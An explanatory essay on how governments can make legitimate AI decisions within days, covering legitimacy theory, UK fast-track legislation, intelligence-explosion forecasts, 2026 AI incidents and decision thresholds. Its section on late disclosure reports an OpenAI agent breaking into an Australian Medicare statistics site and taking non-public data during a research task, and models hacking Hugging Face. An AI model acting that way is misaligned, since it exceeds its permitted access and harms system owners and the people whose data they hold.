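# How governments can make legitimate decisions about AI in days

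## What makes a rushed government decision legitimate?

Governments normally take months or years to make important decisions. Officials collect evidence and publish a proposal, the people affected comment on it, a legislature debates and votes, and a court may rule on whether the result is lawful. Some decisions cannot wait that long. Finance ministers have rescued banks over a weekend, drug regulators have authorised vaccines during an epidemic, and in June 2026 the United States took two widely used AI models offline within a day.

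Time compression means having much less time for a decision than its ordinary procedure needs. Ten days is very little time for a parliament, though it would be ample for a fire chief. The House of Lords Constitution Committee, which checks bills for constitutional problems in the upper chamber of the UK parliament, said in *Legislative standards of the Constitution Committee* (2025) that six weeks is the shortest feasible consultation except in exceptional circumstances. Much of the best evidence on hurried law-making comes from the committee's inquiries.

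### Legitimacy

A decision is legitimate when people have good reason to accept it as rightfully made, even if they disagree with it. In *Legitimacy in the Multilevel European Polity*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2009) describes the practical use of legitimacy as securing "losers' consent", which means that people who dislike a rule follow it anyway, so the state does not have to police everybody. Scharpf adds that the need for legitimacy grows with the sacrifice a government asks for and shrinks where people can opt out. An overnight order to stay indoors therefore needs far more legitimacy than an overnight change to a tax form. Emergency measures often require large sacrifices and don't let people opt out, so governments tend to cut procedure when they need legitimacy most.

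A rushed decision can be legal without being legitimate. The UK parliament may lawfully pass a bill through all its stages in a day. When the government hurried a bill on the succession to the Crown for reasons of "pragmatic business management", nobody suggested that it had broken the law, but according to UK Parliament's *Lords Constitution Committee warns against rush to legislate*, the committee replied that such a reason is "never appropriate".

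Public approval is not enough to make a rushed decision legitimate. For the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when its subjects believe it is. By that definition, a frightened public could make any measure legitimate by approving of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts Weber's descriptive concept with a normative one, which concerns whether power is justified and not just whether people accept it. The normative concept is the useful one for judging emergency decisions, because fear and relief both distort public opinion at the time.

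A legitimate decision can still be wrong. The philosopher John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate and still unjust. By contrast, under what David Estlund calls a correctness theory, democratic procedures are legitimate to the extent that they tend to produce correct decisions. Cristina Lafont objects that citizens would then have to defer to whoever had found the correct answer. A rushed decision adds a practical difficulty, because nobody knows who that is when the decision has to be made.

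### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists often trace legitimacy to three sources. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, defined two. Input legitimacy, or government "by the people", comes from institutions responding to what the governed want, mainly through elections. Output legitimacy, or government "for the people", comes from policies that solve problems citizens share. Vivien Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, argued that these two left out what happens inside government between the demand and the decision. Schmidt called this throughput legitimacy, or government "with the people". It depends on how well the process works, whether officials answer for what they do, whether citizens can get information, and whether organised groups can reach the people deciding.

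Scholars often assume that one source of legitimacy can make up for another, so that good results can excuse thin participation, and bad results matter less if citizens approved the policy. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, argue that throughput is different because even excellent procedure cannot make up for bad results or missing consent, while bad procedure can discredit both good results and consent. Scharpf holds more broadly that no source fully replaces another.

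All three authors had the European Union in mind, which usually decides slowly, but their scheme also helps to show how a short deadline affects legitimacy. Input legitimacy partly survives, because a president who acts overnight is still an elected president, although the voters never considered this particular question. Throughput legitimacy shrinks most, and output legitimacy does not exist yet. A government in a hurry is therefore tempted to ask people to accept its decision now on the promise that events will prove it right. That promise is a weak basis for legitimacy because, if the measure works, the disaster does not happen, and people can argue for years about whether it would have.

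### Accountability

Accountability is a decision-maker's duty to explain and justify a decision to a body that can question it and impose consequences. This definition follows Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which calls the decision-maker the actor and the body the forum. The actor may be a minister or an agency, and the forum may be a parliament, court, auditor or professional tribunal. After the actor explains what it did and why, the forum asks questions and then passes judgement. The actor may then face consequences, from a fine to a forced resignation or a ruined reputation. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, but they don't have to be imposed.

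Much of what governments offer as accountability doesn't meet Bovens's definition. Publishing documents is transparency, and a forum may need those documents, but publishing them doesn't oblige anyone to answer questions. Consultation doesn't qualify either, because it happens before the decision, and accountability in Bovens's sense concerns decisions already made.

Because accountability comes after a decision, it holds up unusually well under time pressure. A minister who has six hours to decide cannot consult the country, but can still answer to a committee the following month. Accountability also influences decisions in advance since, as Bovens notes, officials who expect a hostile judgement adjust their policies to avoid it.

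Accountability has a weak point, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. So many people handle a decision that outsiders struggle to tell who contributed what. The body reviewing the decision can hold responsible the whole organisation, its head, every member, or each official in proportion to what that person did. Bovens finds the last option the fairest, but it depends on knowing who did what, and officials working through the night by telephone leave poor records.

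### Whose deadline is it?

Deadlines differ in who or what sets them, and so in how far a government may plead them as an excuse.

An adversary's deadline comes from someone who wants the decision to go badly. The government often has to infer the deadline from intelligence, may have to keep its reasoning secret, and can bring the danger closer by responding. A market deadline is usually more public, as when depositors are withdrawing money and the government has to act before the bank is due to open on Monday. What officials say can speed up the run. With a disease, there is often no single deadline. More people die with each day of waiting, and officials have to weigh those deaths against what they would learn from another day of evidence.

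Decision-makers set some deadlines themselves. *Fast-track Legislation* (2009), the report of a House of Lords Constitution Committee inquiry into more than 30 hurried bills, describes the passage of the Dangerous Dogs Bill. The British government introduced the bill in June 1991 after a public outcry and wanted it passed before the summer recess. The Commons took every stage in one day, but the Lords then considered it at the normal pace, which led some to ask how urgent it had been. One witness to the inquiry recalled the former Home Secretary Roy Jenkins saying that the best headline of his career was "Jenkins acts", with no mention of what he had done.

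Many deadlines are partly imposed from outside and partly chosen by the government. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered the deployment of the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Lorna Enow's *The 30-Day problem* (2026) connects this rule with the fear that authoritarian states can adopt AI faster. The rivalry is external, but the Pentagon chose the 30-day limit. A government can also create urgency by starting late. The Constitution Committee said of one Northern Ireland bill that ministers could have "introduced earlier and proceeded with less haste", as Scottish Legal News reported in *Lords committee regrets 'constitutionally unacceptable' fast-tracking of Northern Ireland legislation*. It therefore matters when the government first knew of the problem, as well as when it had to act.

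### What haste removes

The evidence that speed produces bad decisions is weaker than critics suppose. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, told the 2009 inquiry that rushed legislation is "invariably bad", but its policy officer could name only one hurried law that had proved unworkable or redundant, the Dangerous Dogs Act. A law professor conceded that the effect of scrutiny on quality is hard to prove.

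The evidence that speed shuts people out is much stronger, because a minister acknowledged it too. The Leader of the House of Lords accepted that outsiders could not take part as much as she would wish. The chief clerk of the Commons went further, saying that in extreme cases their ability to comment is "in practice non-existent". Rushing also limits scrutiny by legislators. The Constitution Committee received the text of the bill on Britain's future relationship with the EU less than 24 hours before it came to the House and could not carry out its normal assessment, according to UK Parliament's *Lords urge post-legislative scrutiny of EU Future Relationship Bill*.

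Some of what goes missing can come earlier or later.

| What haste removes | What a government can do beforehand | What it can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Consult on a plan for this kind of emergency | Hear the people affected before renewing the measure |
| Independent evidence | Keep outside experts on call, with access to the data | Publish the evidence and let outsiders test it |
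| A vote of the legislature | Pass a law fixing who may act, when and within what limits | Ask the legislature to confirm, change or end the measure |
| Court review before the measure takes effect | Keep a judge available at short notice | Let people challenge the measure and obtain a remedy |

Some of these substitutes work better than others. Experts on call may supply most of what a slower inquiry would have found. Officials who consult on a general plan learn little about the particular people an order will affect, and a hearing afterwards comes too late for those people to influence the first decision. A late vote is weaker because the country has already adapted to the measure by the time legislators vote. Everything in the right-hand column works best for a reversible measure, meaning one that a government can later undo with little expense or disruption compared with the harm it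 guards against. For example, a court can order the release of a frozen bank account, but it can do much less for someone whose house has been demolished.

In 2009 the committee proposed that any minister who wanted to hurry a bill should answer eight questions at the start, including why each part was urgent, whether existing law would do, and what review would follow. The question about each part was meant to keep out convenient extras. Sir John Chilcot, a retired senior civil servant, had told the inquiry that officials find it "nearly irresistible" to slip a few in. The committee also wanted a presumption in favour of a sunset clause, which ends a measure on a set date unless the legislature renews it, but ministers preferred to decide case by case.

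A checklist only binds a government if someone enforces it. Baroness Laing, a member of the committee, later complained in the Lords that ministers had not answered some of the checklist's questions about a hurried bill. The House can refuse to suspend its timetable, but the human rights organisation JUSTICE told the inquiry that it knew of no occasion in the previous 20 or 30 years when Parliament had refused a request to speed up a bill.

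### Delay is a decision too

A slow decision is not automatically legitimate. The philosopher Bernard Williams held that a state's first task is to provide security and the conditions for cooperation. On this view, a government that lets a preventable disaster happen while it completes its consultations has failed to meet a requirement of legitimacy. Williams thought that, to be legitimate, the state must also justify how it provides security. Scharpf identifies the same tension in institutions, where safeguards against abuse give more people a veto and each additional veto lowers the capacity to act.

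Fabienne Peter argues, using the example of climate change, that if an elected government fails to take the steps needed to protect its population, its citizens' support cannot settle whether its decisions are legitimate. Peter and Ross Mittiga have both raised the harder question of whether a decision made without democratic procedure could be legitimate when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence about what to do is strong, and the democratic process is failing to respond.

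When a government must decide within days, robust evidence is usually the condition it cannot meet, because if there is no time for a vote, there is no time for a proper investigation either. Peter doubts that evidence often settles political choices even in calmer conditions. The argument therefore supports quick, provisional action well, but it gives much less support to sidelining elected bodies for longer than the danger lasts.

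### Five tests

We can judge a rushed decision, or a decision to wait, by five tests: who made it, what evidence they used, who could object, when the measure ended, and who was accountable for it. The tests leave out results because nobody knows them when the decision is due. Results matter later, when a reviewing body asks whether the decision-maker judged well or was lucky.

Suppose a town's engineer calls the mayor on a Sunday night to say that a diver has found a crack in a bridge pier. Twelve thousand people will cross the bridge in the morning, a full survey takes three weeks, and the council does not meet until Thursday. The mayor closes the bridge by midnight.

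It should be clear who made a rushed decision. The town's charter lets the mayor close a bridge for 72 hours if an engineer certifies a danger. This is an emergency power, legal authority to skip the normal steps because of an urgent danger. The engineer's certificate is its trigger, the finding that allows the mayor to use it. The mayor signs the order by name. If the police chief had instead put out barriers after a call with an aide, and each had later blamed the other, the bridge would have been closed without anyone having decided to close it.

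The evidence is a few murky photographs and a one-page note. That is thin, but reasonable for two hours' work, provided the mayor keeps looking for more. An engineer from the next county, with no stake in the decision, could inspect the pier on Monday.

Some objections can be heard before a decision, and others only afterwards. Suppose a mayor is about to close a bridge, and the hospital is on the far bank. If the mayor calls the ambulance service before signing the order, its duty officer can point this out, and the town can station two ambulances on the near side. A baker who loses the morning's deliveries learns of the closure too late to stop it, but can go to a judge the same day.

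The order closing the bridge lapses after 72 hours unless the council renews it at an emergency sitting. Without an expiry date, the bridge might stay closed for a year, because nobody wants to be responsible for reopening it. On Thursday the mayor explains the closure to the council, which can ask for the photographs and censure the mayor if the photographs do not justify it.

If the survey finds that the crack was only a scrape from a barge, the closure was a mistake but still legitimate. It would have been illegitimate if the mayor had had no report and had shut the bridge to spite a rival on the far bank, even if the survey then happened to find a real crack and the closure might have saved lives.

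A more cautious mayor might have left the bridge open until the council met. Twelve thousand people would then have driven over the pier on four mornings without knowing about the photographs, so they could not have objected. If the pier had held, the council might never have asked why the bridge was left open.

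## Why might governments have only days to decide about AI?

Some researchers expect AI to speed up technological change so much that governments will have to make major decisions in a fraction of the usual time. Others think this is decades away or doubt the change will be so abrupt. Some decisions about AI are already urgent, because a model can find a flaw in a security method within days or break into a government website in an hour.

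### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They use the term "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI does much of the research that improves AI, so that each advance speeds up the next.

They argue that the amount of mental work AI systems can do is growing much faster than the amount of research the world does, which grows by less than 5% a year. Developers use about 4.5 times as much computation each year to train their largest models. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance to about a third each year, and improvements made after training add roughly another factor of three. Multiplied together, these gains are equivalent to using more than 30 times as much computing power every year. The estimates are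 rough. For 2022 to 2024, the 90% range for the growth in training computation ran from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year.

According to the short version of Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the total mental work of AI models is growing more than twentyfold a year. This growth has little effect while AI does only a tiny share of the world's research. But if AI did 1% as much research as people do, it would do 20% as much after one year of twentyfold growth and four times as much after two. From then on, the world's research effort would grow at the pace of AI, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technological progress to speed up as a result.

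They illustrate this by imagining that everything discovered between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the decade after 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert thought that even a 24-hour limit in the real crisis would have led to a much riskier choice.

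If AI accelerated change, people and institutions would not speed up equally, so they would have less time to respond to each event. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to living through the last century's changes while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Legal timetables would not shrink either. At ten times the current speed, as much would change during the House of Lords Constitution Committee's six-week minimum for a consultation as now changes in 14 months.

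They expect this period to force a series of decisions that would be hard to reverse, including:

- how to keep AI systems from overpowering people;
- how to stop whoever controls the most capable AI from seizing power;
- what to do about new weapons, such as engineered diseases and drone swarms;
- whether AI systems have rights;
- who may claim resources in space;
- how to share out enormous new wealth.

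Governments could leave some of these decisions to wiser AI advisers later. Others would come up before such advisers existed, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think an agreement to share power is feasible only if countries start working on it before the intelligence explosion begins.

The argument is more convincing about the amount of research than about what the research would achieve. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be slower where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development and particle physics, and faster in mathematics and computer science. Several items on their list depend on physical technology, so governments might face those decisions later than the ones about software. Even a tenfold speed-up would not by itself leave a government only days. A law that now takes two years would have to pass in about ten weeks, which is uncomfortable but leaves time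 for hearings and a vote. For a government to have only days, there usually has to be a specific danger as well.

### Is AI research speeding up yet?

The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

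A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, sounded more excited. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview that The News International covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Both statements could be true, since AI might be doing a growing share of the work needed to keep progress at its old pace. The October report deserves more weight on speed because it is based on measurements.

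Forecasters disagree too. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more, and AI's rapid advance in mathematics was a major reason for the change. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected research to speed up most in mathematics, so this progress fits their argument, but it is weak evidence about fields that need laboratories. Later that month, in the debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, but still gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

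A one-in-five chance is a good reason to write emergency laws now, since they can take years to pass and have few drawbacks if they are never used. Before using emergency powers, officials would need evidence of a danger they must deal with this week, and a forecast that spans more than a decade doesn't provide it.

### Days, hours and late emails

Some AI capabilities already appear within days. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's researchers used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The model took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. HAWK was still a candidate for a US standard and no working system relied on it, so nobody had to act urgently. If banks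 had been using it, regulators would have had to decide very quickly whether to tell the banks and the public.

Official warnings tend to describe threats that are months away rather than days. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said of AI-enabled attacks that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August more than 100 companies gave a similar warning (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). A government that starts promptly can consult people within a few months, so these warnings are not a reason to skip consultation.

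A government may also lose time because nobody tells it what has happened. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health body, it retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the events using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister later tabled in parliament.

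OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company was reviewing old runs because of another incident in July, when its models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Australia. On 10 September it emailed an inbox where the public can report security problems to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, after a weekend. The news reached the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

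OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the government's nine-day delay was also a problem. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or kept its access, so the delay seems to have done little harm. If the agent had still been inside the system, ministers would have found out more than a week after their own staff could have. Requiring companies to report such incidents would help only if someone in government was assigned to read the reports as they arrived.

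### The pause on cryptography research

A government that learns of a dangerous discovery has to decide whether to publish it. People can't fix a weakness they don't know about, but publishing it helps attackers. The United States faced this choice in 2026 over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank logins, private messages and military networks secure.

Starting in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency, that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China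 might steal the work.

On 3 December, the New York Times first reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. The agency wanted them to confine any further research to a small team that would coordinate closely with it, according to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). Two anonymous sources told Reuters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused and that Google had almost stopped in November. One of them said that Anthropic had held off since October, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). VandeHei could not establish whether all three companies had paused.

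The government had issued a public warning on 2 December, the day before the request came out. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. In a joint statement with two other agencies, it said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). The agencies did not say which systems were affected. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and experts had to explain they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, as Geller reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026).

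OpenAI and Anthropic replied on 5 December in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the US post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies said that they had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also intended to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

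The companies mentioned neither the NSA's request nor a pause, but they seemed to object politely by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more accommodating on a podcast the next day, saying that the government had "correctly" decided that such choices were its to make.

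Reuters' sources said the NSA was meanwhile considering longer-lasting rules. The agency might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit what customers can do with commercial models, and see significant findings first. The security expert Christopher Soghoian predicted that the rules would fail because foreign companies would carry on, and said, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One source said Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

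A short pause was defensible, because the companies could resume their research later but could never take back a published attack. But the pause does badly on the five tests. It is unclear whether the companies were free to refuse. Only they and the government could examine the evidence. Cryptographers outside the companies could not object to a request they had never heard of. Nobody has announced an end date, and the NSA did not answer Reuters' questions. Secrecy about the mathematics was reasonable, but once the NSA had announced that there were discoveries, it had much less reason to hide who had asked for the pause and when it would end.

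### What could a government decide?

Besides pausing research, a government in a hurry can restrict a model before its release. In June 2026, for example, the White House asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American company before a launch. VandeHei has since reported that the administration rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. He compared the NSA's hidden role to "a secret regulatory regime".

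| Decision | Reversible? | What the government cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict a model's release | Yes | The delay for users, including those who defend computer systems |
| Stop a model already in use | Usually | Harm to people who depended on it while it was off |
| Limit training or research | Usually, if the limit is short | Ground lost to rivals who carried on |
| Take control of computing power | Only in part | Cancelled work, and whatever the new controller did with the power |
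| Withhold a dangerous finding | Yes, until someone leaks or rediscovers it | Time that others could have spent on repairs |
| Warn the public | No | Panic, and any clues the warning gave to attackers |
| Contact a rival state | No | Whatever the rival learned |

Even a reversible step can hurt the government that takes it. Defense One (2026) reported that in June 2026 the NSA's own red teams, specialists who attack systems to find weaknesses, lost access to Anthropic's Mythos model.

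Taking control of computing power can be hard to reverse, even though an official can return a data centre to its owner in an afternoon. MacAskill and Moorhouse want computing power spread across democratic countries because whoever controls enough of it might become too powerful to challenge. A government that had taken over most of a country's data centres would have to give up that power voluntarily.

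Warnings and messages to rivals can't be taken back, which is easy to forget because they take little effort to send. If US officials tell Chinese officials that a certain kind of model can break a certain kind of code, the Chinese officials may take better care of their own models, but they may also build that kind of model.

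## When is it better to decide now than to wait for more evidence?

A government that acts as soon as it hears of a possible danger may do a lot of damage over a false alarm, but if it waits to learn more, the harm may happen in the meantime. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a simple rule for comparing these risks. Doctors use a version of this rule to decide whether to treat a patient before doing another test.

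### The rule

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. Let *H* be the harm that acting prevents if the danger is real, after subtracting what the action itself costs, and let *C* be the cost of acting if the danger is not real. A government that does nothing can expect to lose *pH* on average, and a government that acts can expect to lose (1 − *p*)*C*. It should therefore act when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

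The fraction on the right is the threshold. If the harm is nine times the cost, the threshold is 10%, so the government should act even when the danger is probably not real. Most of its alarms may then turn out to be false even if none of its decisions were mistakes.

Suppose a government receives a warning that a new AI model lets amateurs break into water companies' control systems. One in five such warnings has been true in the past, so the government starts with a 20% probability that this one is true. It can ask testing laboratories, which are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors. Taking the model offline prevents £100 million of harm if it is dangerous, but costs its users £40 million if it is harmless. The threshold for taking it offline is therefore a 40/140, or about 29%, probability that it is dangerous, so the warning is not enough by itself.

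If 20 of 100 warnings like this one were true, a laboratory would raise the alarm over 16 of those 20 and, by mistake, over 16 of the 80 false ones. One alarm therefore raises the probability that a warning is true to 50%. A second raises it to 80%, and a third to 94%.

### What another day of evidence is worth

After the first alarm, a government that takes the model offline at once expects to lose £20 million, because there is a 50% chance that it has wasted £40 million. Suppose it waits for a second laboratory instead:

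- Half the time the second laboratory also raises the alarm. The probability rises to 80%, the government acts, and its expected loss is £8 million.
- Half the time the second laboratory finds nothing. The probability falls back to 20%, the government leaves the model online, and its expected loss is £20 million.

The average is £14 million, so the second report is worth £6 million. But if the danger is real, attackers can also use the extra day. There is a 50% chance that it is real, so waiting is worthwhile only if a day's delay would then cause less than £12 million of damage.

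More evidence is useful only if it could change the decision. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, a doctor should withhold treatment without testing; above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing; and a test is worth doing only in between. In the invented example, even a free and instant report would help only if the probability was between about 9% and 62%. After two alarms it is 80%. If a third laboratory then found nothing, the probability would fall to 50% and the government should still take the model offline, so waiting for that report could only reassure ministers.

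The government can act on weaker evidence if a measure costs little and is easy to reverse. Suppose the developer can block the dangerous requests within an hour, and unblock them just as quickly. This prevents as much harm as taking the model offline, but costs users only £10 million if the alarm is false. The threshold for acting therefore drops to about 9%. Acting after the first alarm has an expected loss of £5 million, and waiting for a second report wouldn't reduce it, because the government would block the requests whatever the result. It should act at once and keep testing. If the next two laboratories both found nothing, the probability that the danger is real would fall to about 6%, which is below the threshold, and the government should lift the block. Drug regulators do something similar when they authorise a product in stages.

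| Alarms so far | Probability that the danger is real | Take the model offline (threshold 29%)? | Block some requests (threshold 9%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | No | Yes |
| One | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Two | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| Three | 94% | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, the rule favours the block before any laboratory has tested the model, even though there is a four in five chance that the block is needless. That is reasonable only if somebody does review the block, because the £10 million is the cost of a short one. If officials forgot about it for a year, it could easily cost more than taking the model offline.

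### When two reports are really one

The second alarm raised the probability to 80% only because the two laboratories' errors were independent. If both had used the same faulty test from the same supplier, the probability would have stayed at 50%. Ministers who wrongly treated the reports as independent would believe it was 80%, or 94% after a third report based on the same test.

Counting the same evidence twice would be harmless in this example, because a 50% probability is already enough to justify taking the model offline. The error matters more for expensive measures. If a needless shutdown cost £200 million, the threshold would be 67%. At the true probability of 50%, shutting the model down has an expected loss of £100 million, against £50 million for leaving it alone. Ministers who had counted the evidence twice would overestimate the probability and shut the model down. They would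 also gain nothing by waiting a day for a report that only repeated the first one.

People often treat repeated information as if it were new. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested how people update their beliefs when reports partly overlap. They scored each participant from 0 (fully allowed for the overlap) to 1 (ignored it). The median was 0.68 among 47 people who received overlapping reports and 0.05 among 47 who received independent ones. Higher stakes barely helped, with a median of 0.65. The median fell to zero in a simpler version of the task, which is good evidence that complexity causes much of the problem, although individuals still varied widely.

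In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein write that confidence often depends on how well information fits together rather than how good it is. Evidence that is "both redundant and flimsy" therefore makes people too sure of themselves. Officials should find out where each report came from before counting it as separate evidence. That may take a few phone calls, which is much quicker than commissioning another report.

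### What deadlines do to judgement

People usually make more mistakes when they have to hurry. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) describes this pattern in animals from insects to primates. In one experiment, reported in *Movement characteristics impact decision-making and vice versa*, people doing a simple choice task typically got 86% right when told to decide slowly and 71% when told to decide fast. The slow decisions took about 1.8 seconds and the fast ones about one second.

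In *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues (2024) set a task closer to a minister's. Participants learned how three things affected one another, such as interest rates, trade deficits and savings, and then estimated probabilities. Their estimates were off by an average of 12.6 percentage points when they had 20 seconds to answer, 13.8 when they had nine seconds, and 14.5 when they had six. That is a small effect, given that someone who answered "50%" every time would be off by 18 points. The researchers excluded 15 of the 41 participants, whose errors were so large that they might have been guessing.

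Participants also let a fact influence their estimates when another fact had already made it irrelevant, an error similar to counting a report twice. They did this about as much with 20 seconds as with six. A longer deadline may therefore do little to reduce this kind of error unless somebody uses the time to check how the pieces of evidence are related.

Outside the laboratory, quick decisions can look better than slow ones. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, compared 80,359 moves from 1,592 professional chess games with the best moves a computer found. Players were more likely to find the best move when they moved quickly. One likely reason is that strong players see the answer to an easy position immediately and think longer when they are stuck. Among moves that took equally long in similarly difficult positions, players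 with ten minutes less on the clock were about 0.6 percentage points less likely to find the best move. A reviewing body therefore can't use the time a decision took to tell whether it was careless.

None of these percentages carry over to a cabinet. Ministers with a day to decide can sleep on it, telephone experts and divide up the work, which the participants couldn't do in six seconds. The experiments also had correct answers, whereas ministers may disagree about what a good outcome would be. But the participants weren't worried about being sacked, and they had no opponent who wanted them to choose badly. Double counting is the result most likely to apply, since neither money nor extra seconds reduced it much, though a cabinet has staff who can trace the sources if asked.

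### Do leaders think more crudely in a crisis?

Some psychologists have looked for signs of strain in what leaders say and write by measuring integrative complexity. According to the University of British Columbia's *Suedfeld's Integrative Complexity Research*, this covers whether a person sees different sides of an issue and whether the person connects them. The score doesn't depend on which position a leader takes, so a leader can score highly while arguing for something terrible.

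Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977), in *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, scored government messages from five crises for integrative complexity. Complexity was lower in the two crises that ended in war, in 1914 and 1950, than in the three that ended peacefully, in 1911, 1948 and 1962. As the crisis approached its climax, complexity fell in 1914 and rose in 1962. Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez (1977), in *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity*, found that complexity also fell in United Nations speeches in the months before four Middle East wars, though not in Soviet speeches.

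Suedfeld and Bluck (1988), in *Changes in Integrative Complexity Prior to Surprise Attacks*, suggest that a drop in complexity may help to predict an attack. Such a drop fits a leader who has made up their mind just as well as one who is struggling to think, because a government that has already decided to fight has little reason to discuss the other side's point of view. The finding therefore doesn't establish that pressure leads to war by making leaders think crudely.

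Newer work also suggests that danger does not always lower leaders' integrative complexity. In *The integrative complexity of the heads of government*, Morrison (2023) studied leaders of three great powers. Their complexity was lower in crises that began with violence, but higher in those that threatened the country's existence or could do it grave damage. Leaders with low scores responded more drastically, but this link disappeared once Morrison controlled for the violence and the size of the threat. In a larger analysis of American, British and Russian or Soviet leaders, *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence* (2024), Morrison found that lower complexity went with more reliance on violence and more deaths. The results for who started the violence and who succeeded were not statistically significant.

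All of these studies compare crises, and none varied how much time a leader had, so they are weak evidence that short deadlines damage leaders' reasoning. The 1962 result is a good reason to doubt that short deadlines always do.

### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis blamed several American disasters on groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group stop criticising a plan because they want to agree. His examples included the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He later added stress from outside threats as a cause of groupthink.

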